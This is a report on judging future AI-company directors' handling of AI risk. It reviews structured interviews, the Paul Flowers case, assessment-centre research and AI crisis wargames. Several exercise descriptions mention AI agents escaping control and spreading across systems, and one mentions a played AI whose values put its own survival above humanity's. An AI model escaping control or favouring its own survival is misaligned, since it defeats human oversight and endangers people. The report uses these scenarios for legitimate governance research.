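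These figures may not apply well to directors, who have no manager to watch them work and rate them. Such ratings also mostly reflect performance in a normal week, whereas a director's judgment of AI risk may matter in only two or three meetings over several years. Comparing supervisors' interviews with directors' later conduct would give better evidence, but Enria's survey describes no such comparison.

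### Past behaviour or a described situation

Structured interviews mostly use situational questions, past-behaviour questions or both. Gary Latham and colleagues, who introduced the situational interview in 1980, based it on the theory that people's intentions guide their actions. A good situational question contains a real dilemma, so candidates can't simply pick the answer that sounds best. Tom Janz, who helped develop past-behaviour questions soon afterwards, relied on the simpler idea that people tend to repeat what they have done.

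Situational and past-behaviour questions both predict performance in ordinary jobs, but for senior or complex jobs the evidence favours past-behaviour questions. Allen Huffcutt and colleagues found in 2001 that answers about past behaviour predicted performance better in higher-level posts, and Krajewski and colleagues found the same among managers in 2006. Both studies were fairly small, and neither was about company directors. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a hard decision in a senior job depends on details that don't fit into a few sentences, so a situational question tests whether the candidate can talk sensibly about a simplified version.

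Asking candidates what they *would* do, rather than what a person *should* do, probably doesn't make their answers more predictive. Situational judgement tests, which are written tests in which people choose between possible responses to a described situation, come in both versions. Sackett and colleagues put the average validity of each at 0.26.

### A question for an AI director

A frontier AI developer could ask this past-behaviour question: "Tell us about a time when you helped decide whether to delay a product because of an unproven danger. What did you know, what did you do, and what happened?"

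The interviewers would be allowed to ask only four follow-up questions: what the candidate thought before the meeting, who wanted to go ahead and why, what evidence would have changed the candidate's mind, and who could confirm the story. The sample answers below are invented and set at a company that makes heart monitors.

| Score | Sample answer | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | "The engineers had a worry about the battery. Safety always comes first with me, so we took it very seriously. We launched on time and there was never a problem." | The candidate describes a value and a good outcome, but nothing that they did themselves. |
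| 3 (middling) | "Two of 400 test units had overheated. I asked the chief engineer whether this could hurt a patient, and she didn't know. I argued for a month's delay and the board agreed. We found nothing more, so we launched." | The candidate looked at the evidence and acted on it. But they don't say what the month was for, or what result would have stopped the launch. |
| 5 (strong) | "Two of 400 units had overheated. The chief executive wanted to ship because a hospital group was about to cancel its order. I rang the test engineer, who said both batteries came from one supplier. I proposed shipping the units with the other supplier's battery and testing 2,000 of the rest. We agreed beforehand that one more failure would mean a redesign. Two colleagues voted against me. There were no more failures, so we released them. I should have asked about suppliers a month earlier." | The candidate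 went to the source, found a step that matched the doubt, fixed the rule before seeing the result and held out against pressure. They also name a mistake of their own. |

Interviewers would use 2 and 4 for answers that fall in between. All three products reached the market and none of them hurt anyone, so the scores don't depend on the outcome. Caution alone doesn't earn a high score either. A candidate who blocked a launch for a year without asking what the tests had measured should get a low score, and one who approved a launch after a careful check could get a 5. A quiet telephone call to an engineer counts as much as a speech to the board, because the scale doesn't reward confrontation as such, which some Dutch candidates suspected their supervisors of doing.

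The strong answer is also the easiest of the three to check, because it mentions an engineer, a vote and a customer. Checking matters because a candidate could have invented or polished the answer. One answer is still weak evidence, and a panel would want to ask perhaps five or six such questions before relying on the average score.

### Candidates who have never faced the choice

Many good candidates will have no such story, since a professor of statistics or a former judge may never have had a say in a product launch. Interviewers who give these candidates a 1 are scoring their careers rather than their judgment.

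Wording the question more broadly would help. The essential features are an uncertain danger, a downside to waiting, and someone who wanted to go ahead. A hospital doctor who stopped a drug trial and a civil engineer who closed a bridge have both faced all three. Candidates could pick an example from any field, and the same scale would work.

Some candidates will still have no comparable experience. It seems best to ask everyone both a question about past experience and a situational question, report the two scores separately, and record when a candidate had no past example to give. If only candidates without experience got the situational question, they would have taken a different test from the others, and a 4 on one might not equal a 4 on the other. The situational question might describe a company where one of three tests has suggested that a model could help someone make a weapon, repeating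 the test would take two weeks, and a rival is launching on Friday. A candidate who answers this well but has no past example has shown that they can reason about the problem, but not whether they would resist pressure in a real boardroom.

### The approval of Paul Flowers

In 2010 the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) accepted Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. Three years later the bank nearly failed. MPs on the House of Commons Treasury Committee then questioned both Flowers and the official who had interviewed him, so his interview is one of the few supervisory interviews that outsiders can examine.

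Flowers had joined the bank's board in 2009, after a formal interview with two relatively junior FSA staff. When the bank nominated him as chair the next year, the rules did not require another interview. Clive Adamson, then the responsible director at the FSA, decided to see him anyway, according to Adamson's evidence in the Treasury Committee's *Project Verde* (2014). The *Decision notice* (2014) from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, records that the FSA's successor, the FCA, later confirmed that this meeting was not a formal approval interview.

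Adamson and two colleagues talked to Flowers for 60 to 90 minutes. They asked how he would run the board, how he would work with the chief executive, and what the bank's main problems were. In answer to the last question, Flowers discussed capital, the recent merger with the Britannia building society, and the difficulty of changing the bank. Adamson thought Flowers understood the ideas, though Flowers admitted he was not on top of the technical detail. There was no written test. The three interviewers were unanimous, and one of them, an outside adviser to the FSA, later became a director of the bank.

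They knew that Flowers lacked expertise. Adamson told the MPs that no chair or deputy chair he had dealt with knew less about technical matters than Flowers. He accepted Flowers because the board had 22 members and was hard to manage, and he believed Flowers could run it.

Two safeguards came out of the conversation. Flowers would appoint two deputy chairs with financial experience, and the board would shrink over time. Accounts differ on who insisted on the deputies. The BBC's *Why did regulator ignore Co-op Bank's financial experts?* reported that, according to the successor regulators, the FSA had forced the bank to appoint them. Adamson called it a mutual agreement and recalled that Flowers had suggested it. Either way, the appointments were not a formal condition, and Adamson did not meet the deputies to find out how the arrangement was working.

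The board did shrink, to 14. The deputies, Rodney Baker-Bates and David Davies, had less effect. In 2012 both voted against a plan to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, and the board went ahead. Baker-Bates then asked to see Adamson and told him the deal was a step too far. The regulators had already raised the same concerns with the bank and let it continue its bid while it tried to meet their conditions. The bank withdrew in April 2013 because it did not have enough capital.

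An inexperienced chair who has experts for support still needs to be able to tell when those experts are right. An AI developer could easily make the same arrangement by appointing a well-connected chair and a technical deputy, who could then be outvoted.

At his own hearing, transcribed in the Treasury Committee's *Project Verde* (2013), Flowers put the bank's total assets at just over £3 billion, when its accounts showed £47 billion. Adamson said this was not the man he had met in 2010, who had been "much more cogent". Perhaps Flowers had prepared well for the earlier meeting, or Adamson remembered it too favourably. Scored answers to a few questions about the bank's accounts would have left less doubt. Adamson considered his own interview the tougher of the two, but the BBC's *How did Flowers bloom at Co-op Bank?* reported that it was the less rigorous.

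The Treasury Committee (2014) concluded that the regulator should not have permitted the appointment. It also heard evidence that Flowers had managed the politics of the Co-operative Group and chaired the board well. The Herald's *Bailey tells MPs Co-op's Flowers pompous* reports that Andrew Bailey, a senior regulator, said he had found Flowers pompous but that fellow directors regarded him as effective. So the interviewers may have correctly judged the quality they were looking for. Their mistake was to treat financial understanding as optional for the chair of a bank. A better scoring scale would have corrected that only if it had included financial understanding.

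### What one failure can show

In the Flowers case, senior officials interviewed and approved a candidate even though everyone in the room knew he lacked an essential skill, and a formal safeguard made little difference. Those are good reasons to set minimum requirements that a strong performance elsewhere can't offset, and to check later whether any safeguards work.

The Flowers case is much weaker evidence about how well such interviews predict conduct, partly because the bank's troubles are a poor measure of its chair. Zelmer (2019) found in *Independent Review of the Prudential Supervision of The Co-operative Bank Plc* that the FSA let the merger with Britannia go ahead in 2009, before Flowers took the chair, knowing that the combined bank might need more capital. The bank also lost more than £600 million through misconduct costs and a write-down of its computer systems. The FCA banned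 Flowers from the industry in 2018 for misusing his work telephone and email account, according to its *Final Notice*, and his answer to a question about running a board would hardly have predicted that.

Even a good test passes some people who go on to perform badly. If a supervisor approved 100 people who scored in the top half on a structured interview with a validity of 0.42, about 36 of them would still perform below the average for all candidates. Judging the FSA's interviews would require knowing how the other people it approved performed, and ideally something about those it turned away. The FSA did become stricter. Adamson told the Treasury Committee that about one in ten candidates for senior posts withdrew during the process in 2008 to 2011, and one in five over the next three years. If the additional candidates who withdrew would mostly have done badly, the interviews had improved,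 but if they were a random sample of candidates, the FSA had only made it harder to become a director.

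## Case exercises in assessment centres

Assessors in an assessment centre watch a candidate make decisions, rather than hearing about past ones as an interviewer does. ("Centre" refers to the procedure, which can take place anywhere.) Employers have chosen managers this way since the 1950s, and psychologists have compared many of the results with later job performance. The average correlation between the two, called the validity coefficient, is about 0.3. What the scores mean is still disputed, which matters for scoring a candidate's judgment of AI risk.

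### From officer selection to AT&T

The German armed forces introduced the forerunner of the assessment centre in the late 1920s to select officers, according to *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* (Dewberry, 2024). Three psychologists, a colonel and a medical officer assessed each army candidate for two days. The candidate ran an obstacle course, joined a discussion with other candidates, and taught a group of soldiers a small task, such as making a coat hanger out of wire. In another test, he pulled an electrified metal spring as hard as he could while a hidden camera photographed his face.

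Britain adopted a similar system during the Second World War, and the US Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the forerunner of the CIA, used one to select spies and saboteurs. In one OSS exercise, the candidate had to build a small structure while people working for the assessors undermined and criticised him. This put him under real social pressure, which an interviewer can only ask about. Three psychologists separately rated each candidate on ten qualities, including leadership and emotional stability, using about six exercises for each quality. They then met to agree on the scores.

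The American telephone company AT&T brought the method into business in 1956 with a research project, the Management Progress Study. Psychologists assessed young managers, kept the results from the company and followed the managers' careers. The secrecy mattered because an employer that knows the ratings may promote people for scoring well, and the ratings will then seem to predict success they helped to cause.

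AT&T's subsidiary Michigan Bell began using an assessment centre for actual decisions in 1958. Only 12 organisations ran centres in 1969. A 1970 article in the *Harvard Business Review* made the method popular, and by 1987 more than 2,000 organisations used it.

### The five main exercises

A centre usually combines several of the exercises below. The task descriptions draw on QIC-WD's *Assessment Centers*, a summary of the research for American child welfare agencies. Assessors record different things at different centres, so the last column gives typical examples.

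| Exercise | What the candidate receives | What the candidate does | What assessors might record |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-basket | A pile of emails, memos, reports and requests | Decides what is urgent, replies and takes action | The order of work, the decisions, and any important item the candidate missed |
| Case analysis | A file on a problem in an organisation | Recommends a solution in writing | Which evidence the candidate used, and whether the recommendation follows from it |
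| Oral presentation | A similar file | Presents a recommendation aloud | The same points, and how clearly the candidate explains them |
| Role-play | A briefing on a situation | Talks it through with someone who plays, for example, a client or a subordinate | What the candidate asked, offered and conceded |
| Leaderless group discussion | A problem to solve with other candidates | Tries to reach agreement, with nobody in charge | Who made which proposal, who persuaded whom, and who gave way |

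The case analysis and the oral presentation, both case exercises, come closest to a director's ordinary work, because a board also decides mostly from papers that other people have written. However, a case file usually contains everything the candidate will get. A director faced with an ambiguous test result may do best to ask for information missing from the papers, and assessors can see this only if the exercise gives candidates a way to ask.

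The in-basket exercise suits managers, who handle dozens of small matters, better than directors. In a role-play, the candidate could face a chief executive who insists on a launch date. The group discussion is most like a board meeting, but the candidates are competing for a job and may never have met.

Professional guidelines from 2015 allow organisers to record the exercises for assessors to rate later, as Roch (2024) notes in *Perceptions of assessment center exercises*. A second team can then score the same recorded performance without knowing what the first team thought.

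### From ratings to a result

Designers study the job and choose the qualities it seems to require, such as problem solving or communication. Employers call these competencies, and researchers call them dimensions. Assessors then rate each candidate on each quality, usually straight after each exercise. In some centres, they instead give one rating per quality after the last exercise, based on everything they have seen, according to *Further Evidence for the Validity of Assessment Center Dimensions* (Meriac, Hoffman and colleagues, 2008).

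When assessors rate a candidate after each exercise, the ratings form a grid with a row for each exercise and a column for each quality. The average of a column is the candidate's score for that quality, and the average of a row is their score for that exercise. Assessors combine the ratings into an overall assessment rating, either by arithmetic or by discussing the candidate until they agree. Employers generally base the hiring decision on this rating.

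Assessors also need training. They received 32 hours of it at one US government centre and a day at a British police centre. *Assessment centers* (Jackson, Blair and Ingold, 2024) summarises a study which found that training helps most in identifying weak candidates. That is encouraging for a test of how directors judge AI risk, because passing a bad candidate is probably more dangerous than rejecting a good one.

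### How well the results predict performance

*Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity* (Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues, 1987) combined 107 validity coefficients from 50 studies, covering 12,235 people. The coefficients ranged from -0.25, where people who did better in the centre did somewhat worse afterwards, to +0.78. Much of this spread is chance, because most assessment centre studies had only 40 to 50 candidates. With 50 candidates, a true correlation of 0.29 will typically come out between about 0.03 and 0.55. But chance and other statistical distortions explained only about half of the variation, so some centres probably predicted better than others.

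The average correlation was 0.29, or 0.37 after the usual corrections for range restriction and unreliable performance ratings. Centres predicted better when they used more kinds of exercise, when psychologists rather than managers did the rating, and when candidates also rated one another. The number of days assessors trained made no difference, which seems slightly at odds with the more recent finding about weak candidates.

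The corrected coefficient also varied with the outcome being predicted. It was 0.36 for ratings of job performance and 0.53 for ratings of a person's potential. Perhaps assessors and senior managers share an idea of what a future leader looks like, in which case they could agree with each other and both be wrong. Comparing scores with directors' reputations would therefore be a poor way to check a test of how directors judge AI risk.

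Winfred Arthur and colleagues looked at the separate qualities in 2003. They sorted the many labels that centres used in 34 articles into a short list. The corrected coefficients ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 for six qualities: consideration for others, communication, drive, influencing others, organising and planning, and problem solving. A weighted combination of four of them predicted performance better than the overall ratings had in earlier research. The list also included tolerance of stress, the quality closest to withstanding launch pressure, but they gave no estimate for it.

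Later studies gave lower figures. Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson, in *The Validity of Assessment Centres for the Prediction of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2007), combined 27 coefficients from studies completed since 1985, covering 5,850 people. The raw average was 0.17. Correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.20, and correcting for unreliable performance ratings, with an assumed reliability of 0.52, raised it to 0.28. Assuming a reliability of 0.60, as Sackett and colleagues generally did in their comparison of selection methods, would give about 0.26.

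Hermelin and colleagues think 0.28 is probably too low. Centres are expensive, so employers now tend to screen out weak candidates first, and those who remain are hard to tell apart. In six of the studies, candidates also took a cognitive ability test at the same stage. Its raw correlation with performance was only 0.10, compared with averages of 0.22 to 0.29 in other research, which suggests that earlier screening had already removed many of the low scorers. A test for AI directors would have the same problem, because a nominating committee would send it only people who already looked impressive.

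The averages may also be too high. In both meta-analyses, small studies tended to report higher coefficients than large ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished.

If the correlation of 0.28 is right, a candidate in the top half at the centre has about a 59% chance of being in the top half on the job. Although the exercises are realistic, there is no evidence here that they predict job performance better than a structured interview does.

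### One case exercise on its own

Using only a case exercise might save money, but a single exercise of any type is weak evidence. *A Review of the Content, Criterion-Related, and Construct-Related Validity* (Hoffman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2015) estimated validity separately for five types of exercise, including case analysis, and all five estimates were between 0.16 and 0.19. These differences are too small to guide a choice between the types.

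Several exercises together predict performance better than one does, because a candidate's lucky and unlucky performances partly cancel out. Suppose five exercises each have a validity of 0.175 and scores on any two correlate at 0.3. The average of all five then has a validity of about 0.26, close to what Hermelin and colleagues found for whole centres.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared exercise scores with tests of intelligence and personality. People who did well tended to be somewhat more intelligent and more extraverted, but scores were almost unrelated to conscientiousness or emotional stability. This is a concern when testing directors on AI risk, because a board would want someone who reads the appendix and stays calm under pressure, and the usual exercises don't seem to particularly reward either quality.

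A 2003 analysis by Judith Collins and colleagues found that intelligence and personality scores together correlated at 0.84 with overall assessment ratings, and they suggested that cheap written tests might replace many centres. Meriac and colleagues disagreed, finding across 48 samples that ratings of the separate qualities explained a sizeable part of job performance that intelligence and personality tests missed. Other estimates of this extra contribution vary widely. A 1998 estimate put it at only 2% of the variation in performance once intelligence was known, and a study of police officers put it at 5%.

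### What the ratings measure

Suppose four candidates complete a case analysis and a group discussion, and assessors score each candidate's risk judgment and communication in both exercises. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Case analysis: risk judgment | Case analysis: communication | Group discussion: risk judgment | Group discussion: communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
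| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Scores for risk judgment and communication correlate at 0.8 within the case analysis, and also within the group discussion. But between the two exercises, risk judgment scores correlate at only 0.2, and communication scores correlate no more strongly. It would be more accurate to say that B is good at case analyses and bad at group discussions than to say anything about B's risk judgment.

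Real centres show this pattern so regularly that researchers call it the exercise effect. An analysis of the OSS ratings raised doubts of this kind in 1952. They became hard to ignore thirty years later, when Paul Sackett and George Dreher found that ratings grouped by exercise rather than by the qualities assessors thought they were rating.

Filip Lievens concluded that the exercise effect arises mainly because people behave differently in different situations, although poor design and unreliable assessors also contribute. He was testing the suspicion that assessors form a general impression of a performance and then give it similar marks for every quality. He asked 26 psychologists, 20 managers and 27 students to rate performances that differed in known ways, with some candidates behaving consistently across exercises and others not. The students never separated the qualities properly,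 and the psychologists and managers did so for only one type of candidate.

In 2008 the psychologist Charles Lance argued that assessment centres should stop scoring qualities. Almost all the experts who replied disagreed. Dewberry has since sided with Lance, relying on four studies that used a more powerful method, generalizability theory. This method estimates how much of the difference between candidates' scores comes from each source, such as the candidate's overall level, the exercise, the quality and the assessor.

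The four studies covered about 4,460 people, including applicants for shop jobs in New Zealand and police officers in Britain. When researchers averaged ratings in the usual way to get a score for each quality, between a third and a half of the variation in those scores reflected how well candidates did overall. Another quarter to a third reflected how well they did in particular exercises, in the three studies that estimated this. Stable differences in the qualities accounted for 1% to 2%.

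Defenders of the qualities cite an earlier analysis that put the qualities' share at 22%, but Dewberry answers that its method could not separate them from other influences. Defenders also point to Arthur and colleagues' finding that scores for qualities predict job performance. This isn't conclusive, because each of those scores is an average over several exercises and so also reflects the candidate's overall level. Bad practice doesn't seem to be the explanation either. The four studies looked at carefully designed centres with trained assessors, and in one of them the reliability of a rating was 0.76 with one assessor and 0.87 with two.

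The newest evidence mostly supports Dewberry. *What do assessment center ratings reflect* (Ingold, Heimann and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19 samples with 4,963 candidates. Candidates' overall level and their performance in particular exercises again explained the most variation in ratings. But the contribution of every source, including the qualities being rated, differed substantially from one centre to another. Dewberry's verdict that the case is proved "beyond reasonable doubt" therefore seems right for the typical centre but too strong as a prediction about a new one.

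It is also unclear what a candidate's overall level consists of. It may be ability, or it may partly be the impression the person makes. In one of the studies that Jackson and colleagues summarise, assessors formed similar impressions from short clips taken at the beginning, middle and end of exercises. Those impressions predicted the centre's ratings and were sometimes also related to job performance.

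### A score called "risk judgment"

*Task-Based Assessment Centres and Work Outcomes* distinguishes three ways of interpreting the scores, and a nominating committee would treat a rating of risk judgment differently under each.

The traditional reading is that the qualities are real and each exercise measures them imperfectly, so the committee should average the risk judgment scores from all the exercises and trust the result. In the invented table, A averages 4, while B, C and D all average 2. The committee would treat those three as equals, although B analysed the case fairly well on paper and did very badly in the discussion, and D did the opposite.

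On the task-based reading, which Lance and Dewberry favour, the average has a misleading label, and the committee should instead look at how well each candidate handled each situation. It would learn that B could interpret an ambiguous test result but not defend a view in front of others, and it could ask which weakness the rest of the board could better cover.

*Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues, 2011) supports a mixed reading. In its four samples, scores reflected the exercises, the candidate's general level and a few broad qualities. These qualities have to be very broad, and *A Conceptual and Empirical Review of the Structure of Assessment Center Dimensions* (Meriac, Hoffman and Woehr, 2014) reduced them to administrative skills, relational skills and drive. Risk judgment would probably be merged with planning and ordinary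 problem solving under administrative skills.

The task-based reading looks the safest for AI directors, because a test can score their decisions in particular situations without assuming that those decisions reflect a general trait. But the test then has to include every kind of situation that matters. An organiser who still wants a single score for risk judgment should first check that candidates' scores for it agree across exercises.

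### From managers to board members

Almost all of this evidence comes from people well below board level. The most senior groups in Dewberry's four studies were candidates for senior management in South-East Asia and for chief inspector in the British police. None of the meta-analyses above gives a separate figure for company directors.

Directors differ from these people in ways that probably lower validity. A manager's rating averages over hundreds of decisions, whereas a director will make few serious decisions about AI risk. If the quality of directors' conduct in one such decision correlates at 0.3 with its quality in another, a test that correlates at 0.28 with their long-run average would correlate at only about 0.15 with their conduct in any single decision. Its correlation with their average over three decisions would be about 0.21. These figures assume that the test measures only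 a person's general level. An exercise that closely resembled the real decision might do better, because it could also measure how well the person handles that kind of problem.

Boards also decide as a group. Even if the Co-operative Bank's outvoted deputy chairs had scored excellently as individuals, the supervisor could have learned little from their scores about what the board would do. A leaderless group discussion shows how a candidate argues, but the group has no chair or shared history, and its members don't have to keep working together after the vote. Assessors could instead put the candidate in a discussion with the actual directors, but the result would then depend partly on how those directors behaved that day, which makes it harder to compare candidates.

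There are few documented uses of case exercises for the most senior roles. The closest research concerns individual assessments, which employers use to select executives and other staff. In these, an assessor examines one candidate with several methods and then makes an overall judgment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Individual Assessments and Job Performance* (Morris, Daisley and colleagues, 2015) combined 39 studies and found that assessors' recommendations were useful predictors of performance. These assessments can include interviews and written tests as well as exercises, so the result doesn't show that a case exercise would work for a chief executive.

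In-basket tests have had some use with general managers, and *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* recommends them for selecting general managers. But general managers, unlike non-executive directors, run a business day to day, and their inboxes reflect that. Non-executive directors make up most of the board at many companies, yet there seems to be no published study that compares their scores on a case exercise with their later conduct in office.

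## AI crisis tabletop exercises and wargames

A case exercise usually ends when the candidate recommends a decision. In a crisis exercise, participants learn what happened next and must decide again, often while arguing with one another and running out of time. Armed forces have long rehearsed wars this way. Since 2018, researchers have built similar exercises about AI, in which people play presidents, ministers and heads of AI companies.

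These exercises probably resemble what a board faces in a crisis more closely than an interview or a written case does. But their organisers mostly want to train people or find weaknesses in plans, and the published accounts don't include scores for individual players.

### How an exercise runs

RAND, an American research institute, has published a detailed account of its sessions. Its "Day After AGI" series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A session lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation from them. It runs like this:

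1. The organisers assign roles. Each player becomes one of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and represents that official's department without having to imitate the real person. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor.
2. An expert gives the opening brief. A cyberattack has hit vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. The players can ask questions.
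3. The players discuss their aims and the options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and then advise the president. With two rounds and a debrief to fit into two hours, they have less than an hour for this.
4. The expert returns with an inject, which is new information that changes the situation. A week has passed in the story, and investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls and that are spreading through computer systems worldwide. The players decide again.
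5. In the debrief, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

Notetakers write down the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from different sessions to find the questions on which the players' advice depended.

### When moves have consequences

RAND wrote the second brief for Robot Insurgency in advance, so even a group that had advised shutting down every robot in the country would hear a week later that the agents had spread. In a wargame, under a RAND definition quoted in *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), the players would have had to live with the consequences of that advice.

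Organisers use the terms "tabletop exercise" and "game" loosely. RAND sometimes calls its AGI sessions games, although they are discussion exercises. Intelligence Rising is a game about an international AI race in which the players' moves change the story, but its designers call it a tabletop exercise. A safer way to tell the two formats apart is to check whether the second turn depends on what the players did in the first.

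If players' moves can change the scenario, someone has to decide what each move achieves, which is called adjudication. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways of doing this. The facilitator can rule on each move or leave the decision to a separate group of adjudicators, known as a white cell. Some games use a table that compares the resources each side has committed. The game Intelligence Rising combines the facilitator's judgment with dice.

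Dice make the story less predictable, but they would distort a test that scored players by results. If a facilitator ruled that a plan to steal a rival's research succeeds on a roll of 3 to 6, two teams with identical plans would get different results four times in nine. Assessors would therefore have to score the plan rather than its result.

By contrast, a scripted exercise gives every group the same second problem, which makes groups easier to compare, but foresight in the first turn doesn't help players in the second. If a player arranged at the start for a fallback like the one for GPT-4o, the script would still present the same launch crisis.

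*Wargames as Data* (2023) describes this as part of a wider trade-off between usefulness for analysis, realism and engaging play. In its example, the International Crisis War Game, players with nuclear and cyber expertise form a national security cabinet for three hours. The researchers chose fictional countries and a scripted enemy to study one specific question, at the risk of boring the players.

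### The main AI exercises

| Exercise | Players | Roles | Turns | What determines the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8 to 12 | US and Chinese governments, and two AI companies | Several, each covering about two years of the story | The teams' moves, the facilitator's rulings and dice |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 10 to 16 | Senior US security officials | Two, a week apart in the story | A script |
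| RAND Europe's exercises | 15 to 20 senior officials | Members of a national cabinet | Two | A script |
| Institute for Security and Technology's exercise | People attending a technology symposium | US agencies and foreign governments | A continuous crisis with new information | The organisers' injects |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | About 12 | Governments, AI companies, safety researchers and an AI system | 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months | The players' moves, the facilitator and a forecast of AI progress |

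Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. Researchers with links to Cambridge and Oxford developed it. Between September 2020 and July 2024, three of them ran the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse. In each turn, a team chooses two actions of any kind and divides its research effort between projects. It can keep either secret. All the teams commit to their choices before the facilitator reveals what happened.

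A team can win by building a large lead in military, cyber or other power, or by safely developing "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. Everyone loses if a team deploys such AI without enough safety work, or if global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

RAND has run hundreds of sessions in its series, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Two other scenarios have published results. In an *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen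 and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs of Viral Uplift with 119 participants. In that scenario, an accidentally released virus, designed with AI, causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

RAND Europe brought the same format to Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Players acted as the government of a country that had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone could download, so the government lost most of its influence over how people used the technology.

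The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held its exercise in Washington on April 8, 2025. Players received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI developer might have lost control of a system. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses, and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI. Some players represented the CIA or the State Department and others China, so they had different priorities as they tried to work out what had happened.

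The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, bases its exercise on its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. More than 200 people had taken part by the time SHRM, an American human-resources association, listed the project's work. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI system. Dice rolls at the start set the AI's values, which put its own survival above humanity's interests if the two conflicted.

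### What players did when the evidence was unclear

In every run of Robot Insurgency, players spent part of the first turn trying to work out who was responsible for the crisis. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war that called for a forceful response. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system had escaped control, they thought they would need China's rapid cooperation to stop it from spreading. The United States could hardly threaten China and seek its help at the same time, so acting on a wrong guess could have made the crisis worse.

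The players therefore looked for steps that would help no matter who was to blame. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were a similar step. Assessors could note whether a candidate looks for such steps or only argues about whether a dangerous-capability finding is right.

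Fear of another attack pushed players towards more aggressive and preventive action, even when that action would itself be disruptive. This may be reasonable, since waiting is more dangerous if more attacks are coming. But it also means an organiser can make the same group look bold or cautious by changing a sentence in the brief.

The European officials had trouble deciding when the speed and scale of the attacks had turned an ordinary security problem into a national emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks and had to depend on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government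 had backed the wrong company.

Non-executive directors are in a similar position, and may have approved the strategy that has gone wrong. The obvious remedies, which the officials also proposed, are to agree on thresholds in advance and to have access to independent experts. But none of the three groups had thresholds, so the exercises can't show how much time thresholds would have saved. Frontier AI developers do have them, and Anthropic still found it hard to decide whether Mythos 5 had crossed one.

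Players in Two Moonshots also had trouble with definitions. They needed to know whether the technical claims of China and the American company were true, and how long they thought they had to act depended partly on what they meant by AGI. In Viral Uplift, players' advice depended on whether they thought AI had made biological weapons somewhat easier to develop or had changed the threat completely.

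The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) found a similar lack of preparation in Washington. It quotes Peter Huang, one of the players, who said that no plan or manual existed for any of these events and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. If Huang is right, directors will still need good judgment after their company has written its thresholds and procedures.

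### What players did when a rival was close

In almost all the Intelligence Rising games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of delaying because of imminent safety concerns, but no team ever took it. Many of the players already knew about AI safety, and players in company roles had often spent much of the game telling governments how important it was.

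Chance is unlikely to explain the absence of delays. Suppose 40 independent games each gave a team the option to delay. If teams generally took that option 7% of the time, all 40 games would pass without a delay only about one time in 18.

The rules of the game are a more plausible explanation. Teams often reached the technology on the final turn, when it was too late to benefit from a delay. Deploying it safely is also a way to win, and losing has no consequences for players outside the game. A real director would have to deal with the effects on the company and their own reputation, and possibly a lawsuit. The result is therefore good evidence that caring about safety does not by itself make people delay in such a game, but weak evidence of how often real boards would delay.

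The companies' behaviour earlier in the game may be more informative. Teams tended to put most of their research effort into making AI more capable, then hurried to add the missing safety work near the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. Some signed agreements to slow down but secretly carried on. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or cooperate, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research effort said no.

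Players sometimes paused development before reaching the most advanced AI, and those games often went better. In almost every game, at least one team began advocating for safety, sometimes only halfway through. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect this could reflect the players' own views, or even a cynical attempt to gain influence. A test of AI risk judgment should therefore include a decision well before the launch, when caution requires less sacrifice, and compare what candidates say in public with what they order in private.

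In quite a few games, the runner-up and its allies attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI, often with cyber operations and sometimes with military force.

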